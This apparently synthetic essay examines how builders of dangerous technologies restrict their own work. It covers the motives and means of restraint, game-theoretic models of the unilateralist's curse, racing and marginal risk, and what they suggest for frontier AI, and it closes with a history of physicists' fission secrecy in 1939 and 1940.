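# When the builders of dangerous technology restrict it: nine cases, and what they suggest for advanced AI

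## Why builders restrict their own technology, and by what means

A creator restriction is a limit that people place on the making, spread or use of a technology they have built or could build. In 1939, physicists tried to keep results on nuclear fission out of the journals. In 1974, biologists put off certain gene-splicing experiments until they knew more about the risk. In 2026, AI companies have held back models they had already trained. These limits varied widely in form and duration, but in each case the people holding back could have gone ahead.

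Regulation is a restriction that a legislature, court or agency imposes on the builder. For example, the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets government agencies put a secrecy order on a patent application that bears on national security. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the act as a precedent. It also cites a creator restriction from the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed among themselves to rule out some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms).

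In practice, builders' own restraint is hard to separate from government restriction. Physicists started the secrecy in nuclear physics, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts, and the US government then institutionalized it when it supplied the infrastructure for the bomb project. More recently, on 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods, and they consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of this secrecy was the companies' own idea.

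Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made "containment" the central term of the book *The Coming Wave*. In an extract, *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (2023), Suleyman defined it as the ability to control a technology, limit it and if necessary close it down, at any stage of its development or deployment. This includes laws, treaties and social norms as well as anything the builders do, so a creator restriction is at most one part of containment. In a second extract, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), Suleyman conceded that containment does not look possible on the face of it, but insisted that it must be.

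Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a narrower and more drastic proposal. In *Wired*, Joy (2000) called for "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy targeted genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and thought defensive shields would be about as dangerous as the things they guarded against. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. Much of the later argument about AI still concerns that disagreement. If development is inevitable, a builder who holds back affects only who develops the technology first, and perhaps when.

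One good reason to look to builders is that they usually learn of a danger before anyone else and have the most control before the technology spreads. Suleyman observed that makers quickly lose control of the path their inventions take once they are out in the world, but that decisions at the source can still shape what follows.

### Motives

The most obvious motive is fear that someone else will use the technology to do harm. A version of this fear lay behind Joy's favourite precedent, the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. By Joy's account, the reasoning was that the weapons would take an enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorist groups could then duplicate them easily. A country that develops such weapons does the hard research for its enemies, so it is safer not to start.

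Builders may restrict a technology because they fear an accident, which could happen without anyone intending harm. A modified microbe might escape from a careful laboratory, or a self-copying machine might not stop. But this fear does not always lead to a restriction. Joy recounted how a calculation by the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation reduced the estimated danger to three in a million, and the physicists went ahead with the first test. With AI, the corresponding fear is that people will lose control of a system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that this risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

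Unlike both fears, conscience doesn't depend on a forecast. Someone may refuse to take part in a project while expecting it to go ahead anyway. Joy wrote that a software engineer who came to believe that more reliable software made the world worse would have a personal duty to stop making it.

Another reason to restrict a technology is competitive advantage, because secrecy that keeps it from dangerous people also keeps it from competitors. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, it limited the model's use for hacking and bioweapons, and also limited developers' use of it to build competing language models. The opinion piece *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* accepted the first limits as well justified but objected to the limit on competing models, finding that the safety argument for it "rang hollow".

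Fear of liability for harm or of stricter future rules can also restrain builders, even when they misunderstand the law. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) cites the mechanised sawmill, which people in England left alone for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed it. A company may also restrict itself in the hope that legislators will leave it alone or write its practice into law. Amodei proposed five principles for a law on the most capable AI and described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledged that advocating regulation gets Anthropic accused of hype and of "regulatory capture", meaning shaping the rules to suit itself.

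Most builders have had several of these motives at once. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, is one example. *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* records that his war work included a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun. After the war, a research scientist working on controlled missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for a government research committee. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter of refusal.

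In that letter, *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) objected on grounds of conscience to taking part in the bombing or poisoning of defenceless people. He also predicted that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. And he was angry about who had been making the decisions. He thought wartime secrecy had given unlimited powers to the people scientists trusted least, and would kill science if it continued in peacetime. Wiener knew that he was now censoring himself, but he distinguished this from outside control: "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate." According to Strand, in *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, he acted on the same principle that month when he cancelled a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was funding it.

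Today's AI companies have a less self-denying mixture of motives. Amodei wants to slow down for safety and also wants to stop authoritarian states from building advanced AI first. He argues that Anthropic can do more to improve the industry's practices if it leads, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. All of these aims are compatible with Anthropic selling the best model, but that doesn't settle what its motive is. It seems more useful to ask what a limit costs the company that sets it. A limit that gives up revenue is decent evidence of real concern, while one that mainly hampers competitors is weak evidence. Motive also gives some idea of how long a limit will last, since a company that restricts access to protect its lead has little reason to continue once the lead has gone.

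### Six means

Builders have used six main means, often in combination.

- Secrecy: they keep a result, method or design to themselves.
- Moratorium: the people able to do certain work agree to stop it, usually for a time and often without any legal force behind the agreement.
- Built-in lock: they put a barrier inside the product, such as a code that a nuclear weapon needs before it will arm.
- Restricted access: they let chosen users work with the technology on set terms and turn everyone else away.
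- Conditional promise: they carry on, and state in advance what would make them stop.
- Binding legal structure: a company writes the limit into its charter, ownership or contracts, so that its own managers cannot easily drop it.

Restrictions set builders back at different times. A scientist who keeps a result secret immediately loses priority and recognition, and secrecy works only if everyone who has the result keeps quiet. During a moratorium, builders lose working time. One organisation can stop alone, but its rivals carry on. Anthropic, for example, postponed training its next model by at least six weeks from November 2026. In the announcement, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

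A builder who makes a conditional promise, by contrast, gives up almost nothing until the condition is met. Amodei made a very loose promise of this kind in passing. He believes that safe AI is possible, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nobody outside the company can check whether that condition has been met, because it refers only to what the company's leaders believe. Written promises can be easier to check if they name a test and the result that would trigger the restriction.

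### The terms for AI

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers called model weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections between nodes in the network, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. Weights matter for control because they are a file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and remove its limits.

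A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power. As the technology improves, a model that its developer held back as a frontier model can be ordinary a few years later.

Safeguards, the training and filters that developers use to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, are the nearest thing AI has to a built-in lock. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. How well safeguards work depends on who has the model's weights. A developer that keeps the weights and lets people use the model over the internet can watch for abuse, tighten a filter or cut someone off. If it publishes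 the weights, it can do none of this to the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the risks of a published model spread irreversibly and that its safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

For AI, restricted access means that only users chosen by the developer can run the model, and on its terms. This is stricter than the usual commercial arrangement, in which the developer keeps the weights but anyone with an account can use the model.

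A frontier safety framework is a company policy that promises certain protections if the company's AI reaches certain capabilities. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such measures are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legally required.

### How a restriction ends

A secret loses its value, even without a leak, when a rival independently reaches the same result. Secrecy can delay this but not prevent it. In the 2026 cryptography case, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses, though neither company has disclosed whether they were the same ones. Both companies evidently expect others to follow. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from similar discoveries, and they are moving their own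 systems to newer standards, which rest on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027. Their secrecy will have worked if defenders finish that change before an attacker finds the weaknesses, even if someone publishes everything soon afterwards.

A leak gives outsiders the technology itself. Ideas and software are especially vulnerable to leaks because, as Joy pointed out, nobody has to mine or refine them like uranium, and copying them is free.

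A moratorium is more vulnerable than secrecy to a defector, meaning someone who does the restricted thing while others hold back. The defector doesn't need to steal a secret, only to have the ability and a reason. One defection also lets everyone else make the marginal-risk argument, which is that going ahead adds little danger because others have done the same or soon will. This argument is sometimes correct, but people who wanted to go ahead from the start can use it too.

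A more powerful body can overrule the builders. Wiener's refusal to give an aircraft company a copy of his paper was weak from the start, because a government organisation owned the paper and the company was free to ask that organisation for it. Wiener acknowledged this by calling his own protest "pro forma". He could still control his future work, and he wrote that he did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

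Builders can also rewrite their own rule. This is the hardest ending for outsiders to judge, because a company that has learned something and a company that has given in to competition may publish much the same revision. Events between the original rule and the revision can help distinguish the two. New evidence about the danger is a good reason to loosen a limit, but a rival's product launch suggests that the company was responding to competition.

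Finally, the builders may lift a restriction because the danger proved small. The restriction still served its purpose by giving them time to find out, but keeping it afterwards would have prevented useful work for no benefit.

Restrictions that never end are easy to overlook. Maas argued in Verfassungsblog that people remember failures of arms control better than technologies that nobody built, and so underestimate how often restraint has worked. States undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Cost, infighting and lack of interest explain many of the cases in his survey, so not all of them are evidence of caution, and he grants that the reasons can be hard to separate. But he also thinks the survey may be missing cases, because it includes only those that somebody documented.

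## The incentives that weaken a restriction

Restraint may work more often than people remember, but a builder who holds back still has to consider everyone else who could go ahead. Much of the pressure to weaken a restriction comes from this rivalry. Honest disagreement about the danger can also break a restriction, even among people who aren't seeking personal gain.

### One optimist is enough

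Suppose that N laboratories could each publish a dangerous result, that publishing would be a mistake, and that each laboratory has a chance p of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If they judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 5%, for example, that chance is 23% with five laboratories and 64% with twenty, even though each laboratory's own chance of making the mistake is still 5%.

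Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their fuller model, an initiative has an unknown true value V*. Each party's estimate is V* plus a random error, and the party acts if its estimate is above zero. When V* is negative, a party wrongly acts if its error exceeds −V*, which has probability p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. The chance that at least one of N parties wrongly acts is then 1 − F(−V*)^N.

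If the parties' errors in estimating an action's value follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the action's true value, V*, is −1, a single party wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. If V* is −3, the chance for four parties is only about 0.5%. The curse therefore matters most for moderately bad ideas, about which sensible people can disagree.

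Everyone in this model wants the common good, and nobody is biased towards acting. But the highest estimate determines the outcome, and it tends to lie further above the truth as the number of parties grows. Bostrom and colleagues describe a possible real case from the late 1970s, when staff at *The Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Perhaps four governments knew the mechanism, and all had kept it secret. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy was itself doing harm, and Bostrom and colleagues do not claim that they were wrong. He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies while most of the field held back, may be another example.

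The curse also works in reverse when a decision needs everyone's consent. The most pessimistic party then decides, so a moratorium that only a unanimous vote could lift would tend to last too long.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. The parties might pool their evidence and reasoning, though this doesn't help when the dispute is about whether to share the information. A party can also, without talking to anyone, estimate what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and declined. In one version of the model, where good and bad initiatives are equally likely, a party should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two parties, and 1 when there are four.

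A party can also keep its own opinion but leave the decision to the group, by following existing laws or customs, holding a majority vote, or doing what it thinks a majority would choose. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because height has nothing to do with optimism. But a vote limited to those able to build a technology leaves out people who thought it too dangerous to pursue and so never acquired the ability.

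The main objection is that lone dissenters have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this case more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that even if the curse helped when scholars were too deferential, it could still do harm in modern science, which rewards originality.

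Another essay, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw in all collective action, because agents who allow for it can largely avoid it. The strength of the curse also depends heavily on how independent the laboratories' judgments are. Laboratories that read the same papers will share some mistakes, and if they shared all of them, twenty laboratories would be no more dangerous than one.

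### Racing

A prize for finishing first gives builders a reason to go ahead even when they judge the danger correctly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c (its skill at building AI), drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

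A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already has a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster if it does. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en).

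Among teams that know their own capability, weaker ones cut more corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second team, so its safety level depends on the capability gap Δ between them. In the formulas below, x is the winner's capability, and safety levels cannot exceed 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
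| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ ≥ en |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)^n/[(n + 1)µ^n] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise add (µ − e)^(n + 1)/[e(n + 1)µ^n] to this |

Setting µ = 2, so that skill can matter twice as much as skimping on safety, gives these illustrative risks:

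| What teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams usually do. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With the importance of skill at µ = 4 and enmity at e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

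More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp on safety. But this result depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. As Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*, a static model leaves no room for teams to watch one another and respond. Armstrong and colleagues also count only the winner's precautions, and assume that every precaution slows a team down.

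Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also found that more competitors mean more danger, using a different model in which a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. With three equal labs, each takes into account only a third of the danger its speed creates for the industry, but keeps the whole advantage of arriving early. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. A rule binding all three labs to the pace that suits them jointly would lower the 75% to 6%.

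Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that labs would race at the assumed speed, so these percentages are not forecasts. More usefully, Gan finds that if one of the three labs slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, since each would gain by speeding up again.

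People in experiments respond to the same pressures. *Humans Are More Diverse* describes one such game, from Domingos and Han. In each round a company can develop safely and advance one step at a cost, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half steps while its risk of a setback grows. Unsafe development earns more in every round, and any losses from it come only later. In a similar game, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that players responded to their opponent's earlier choices. It is uncertain how far this applies to a company with a board and a safety team.

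### When restraint is stable

Whether two builders can both keep to a restriction depends largely on what either would gain by abandoning it alone. The payoffs in this table are invented, and each cell lists builder A's payoff first and builder B's second.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, T |
| A goes ahead | T, 0 | 2, 2 |

T is what a builder gets by going ahead while the other holds back. Suppose the danger removes much of the value of being first, so T = 3. If B holds back, A does better to hold back too (4 against 3), and the same is true for B. Restraint is therefore stable without a law to enforce it. But if B goes ahead, A does better to go ahead as well (2 against 0), so a race is also stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

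If T rises to 5, A does better by going ahead whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go ahead and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back.

Even in the stag hunt, a builder needs enough confidence that the other is holding back before it will do the same. If A thinks the probability that the other is holding back is q, holding back is worth 4q on average and going ahead is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Holding back is better only if q is above two thirds. A builder who is 60% sure of a rival's restraint will therefore go ahead, even though both would prefer that both hold back. An inspection that raised this confidence to 70% would change the decision.

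Some AI leaders have described their position in much these terms. Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Leaders risk little by saying so when nobody expects the condition to be met.

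Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that each decide when to stop for good, with the risk of disaster rising as the technology advances. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition advances the technology only to a definite limit. If detection is slow enough, both may continue until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops first falls behind while it waits for its rival to notice. Low trust has the same effect, because a firm that thinks its rival may never stop has little reason to stop first. But when trust is moderate, faster detection can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which undoes an agreement to stop early.

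Restraint can survive even a prisoner's dilemma if the builders meet repeatedly. With T = 5, a builder who races while the other holds back gains 1 in the first round, but loses 2 in every later round if the other then races too. Holding back is the better choice if, after each round, the chance of another is at least one in three. If the cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, that chance has to be at least 58%.

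*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a model in which firms can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At middling risk either racing or restraint can last, and at high risk only restraint does. Hidden progress also makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to the Precipice* found instead that knowledge raises the risk, but the teams in its model could not respond to each other's moves. The later models are therefore the better guide to a restriction that builders have to keep up over time.

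*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies comparable reasoning to countries and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. Rivalry therefore need not defeat restraint. The main difficulty is that builders may disagree about the danger. If A believes that T is 3 and B believes that it is 5, B will go ahead, and A will too because it expects B to. Better evidence of danger might encourage restraint as much as better inspection would.

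### Rediscovery

A secret is likely to end sooner when more rivals are looking for the same result. Suppose, for illustration, that four rivals each have an independent 10% chance per month of reaching a secret result. The chance that all four fail in a given month is 0.9^4, or about 66%, so the secret has a 34% chance of ending each month and lasts about three months on average (1/0.34). With N rivals and a monthly chance q for each, the average is 1/[1 − (1 − q)^N] months. At the same 10% chance, the secret would last ten months on average with one rival and less than two with eight.

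The less time a builder expects to gain by keeping quiet, the less reason it has to give up credit or sales. Three months may still be worth having if someone can use them to prepare a defence.

In practice, the monthly chance probably rises as a field advances, and it may jump when rivals learn that the thing can be done. Rivals who depend on the same instrument or earlier result will tend to succeed or fail together.

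A rival who rediscovers something will not necessarily use or publish it. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took, so it might cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments. At first he decided to tell nobody, and others may well have done the same. But when war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. A secret can therefore remain secret for a while after it is rediscovered, but each rediscovery adds someone who could reveal it, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

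Secrecy can speed up a race. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan treats this as an ideal case, since real labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also leaves out the risk that people will misuse the findings, which is often the reason for secrecy.

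### The marginal-risk argument

The argument that joining in adds little danger is strongest when the danger is already widespread. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), on models whose weights anyone can download, judges the added risk minimal if a new model offers only what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. In that case, a costly safeguard on the new model may not protect anyone.

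This reasoning causes trouble when every developer follows it. Suppose that ten developers each add an independent 1% chance of disaster. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so together they create a 9.6% chance of disaster. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the risk from the other nine, so none has to decide whether the 9.6% total is acceptable.

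The essay *Marginal risk is BS* uses a similar example and concedes that such simple sums can overstate the risk each developer adds. Developers use similar technology, so their risks are correlated. If one shared flaw accounted for the whole 1%, ten developers would be no more dangerous than one, and the marginal-risk argument would be right. A disaster can also be overdetermined, meaning that any one of several developers would have caused it.

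In a reply to the essay, a reader imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. Whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The total risk is 89.3%, compared with 86.4% for two developers, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The argument looks most convincing here because the situation is already terrible. The essay's author answered that at such odds a lone developer would probably not want to start, which makes the situation a stag hunt.

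The effect of a limit on added risk also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest AI models already available. Under the second baseline, if a developer may release anything that adds no more than 1 percentage point of risk, ten successive releases can each pass the test and together add 10 points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of the same "boiling frog" effect and notes that AI developers use inconsistent baselines.

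Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. They argue that this reasoning works for misuse only if criminals know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using the two models together. It fails for accidents such as bad health advice, because more users means more people harmed.

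A company also has to know how capable and how well protected a rival's model is. In 2025 Anthropic was not certain whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had passed a danger threshold, and judging a rival's model is likely to be harder. If every company measures itself against the weakest safeguards on the market, the least careful developer sets the standard. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent this by requiring the company to keep stronger safeguards than the rival and to announce any change. These conditions are sensible, but they still allow the company to weaken its safeguards.

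### Promises that fall due later

A company can easily make a conditional promise that it will not want to keep, because the promise costs so little at first. Suppose a company promises to halt work if its AI gains some dangerous ability. It puts the chance of this at 10%, and halting would cost $10 billion, so the expected cost of the promise is $1 billion. The benefits, such as public trust and easier recruitment, begin at once. If the ability appears, keeping the promise will cost the full $10 billion, and the company will already have enjoyed many of the benefits.

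The company will then compare the cost of keeping its promise with the cost of breaking it. If breaking the promise would cost only $2 billion in lost reputation, a company that cares about money alone will rewrite it. A company that foresaw this from the start would have expected the promise to cost just $200 million. Competition makes the problem worse because a halt costs most when rivals are close behind, which is probably when the dangerous ability will arrive.

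Companies have rewritten such promises. As Williams and colleagues describe, Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its limits in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting government. The 2024 version let it consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse a further "walk-back on pause commitments", which the company had justified by citing competition.

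A company's leaders may care about more than money, though, and putting a promise in writing can make it more expensive to break. Williams and colleagues point out that if a company recognises a risk, adopts a safeguard and then weakens it, the company will have a harder time arguing in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

Many written promises are too vague for outsiders to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the policies of twelve companies, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their tolerance for risk in terms that outsiders could verify. A company may not need to rewrite a promise that vague, because it can decide that the promise's condition has not been met.

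## Atomic scientists from 1939 to 1950

Nuclear physicists came under most of these pressures within about a decade. In 1939 and 1940 they tried to keep results on nuclear fission out of print. In 1945 and 1946 some of the people who had built the atomic bomb tried to influence how governments used and controlled it. By 1949 the scientists could only advise the US government, and a committee of leading weapons scientists recommended that it not develop the hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had thought the early secrecy absurd, was one of the strongest opponents of the hydrogen bomb.

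### An appeal for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about secrecy before anyone knew how to produce a nuclear chain reaction. As the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard realised in 1933 that such a reaction might be possible if a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two. Those two could strike further nuclei, and the process would continue, releasing enormous amounts of energy. Szilard patented the idea in Britain. A patent usually makes an idea more public, as Katja Grace pointed out in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, but Szilard persuaded the British government to keep this one secret. In 1935 he also proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction unworkable,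 which was true of the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

In January 1939 news reached New York that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus. If fission also released neutrons, Szilard's chain reaction might work after all. Szilard asked Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later said that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi had just fled Fascist Italy and knew what dictatorships were like, so they disagreed mainly about the physics.

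On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was also working on fission. He suggested that it might be necessary to stop publication, and said he would send a cable if physicists in America agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own fission experiments, but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

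The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing by the middle of the month. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. Bostrom and colleagues later proposed following the majority's wish as one remedy for the unilateralist's curse.

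When Fermi heard of the French paper, he concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. He also thought that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot-Curie would have to stop publishing too, since they could read his results while he could not see theirs.

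On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them until it was clear that they would do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. A group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and the organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States. Niels Bohr, the senior Danish physicist, doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

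Joliot-Curie refused in early April, cabling that "my opinion is to publish now". Weart lists several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team needed to publish first to get money for research on nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. They thought privately circulated papers would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A news agency had also wrongly reported that an American group had announced the same discovery in February.

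The French team also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group supported it. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. This looks like the stag hunt described earlier, in which a builder holds back only if it is confident enough that the others will too. The plan had more support than the French team realised, and they might have learned this from one more letter.

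Columbia then released its own papers. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. Weart judges that the French paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

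### What secrecy gained and gave away

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing. Szilard asked a government committee on uranium to organise secrecy, and proposed paying young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. The government would not act, and in April 1940 an admiral attending the committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

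Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper concluding that a nuclear reactor was probably feasible, and asked the journal not to print it. He then persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis. Anderson and Fermi had been measuring how many neutrons carbon absorbs, to find out whether graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. The results were encouraging, and Szilard wanted them kept secret. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept them secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist to whom the Columbia group deferred, asked him to.

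In June two physicists at Berkeley published a result that pointed towards plutonium. They had not seen its connection to weapons. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just joined a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, and on his own initiative he wrote to journal editors proposing that they send him papers on fission before printing them. Breit's committee circulated the papers by post for comment, released the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

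The plan that had failed in April 1939 succeeded about fourteen months later. The physics had advanced, but the larger change was that France was falling to the German army. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

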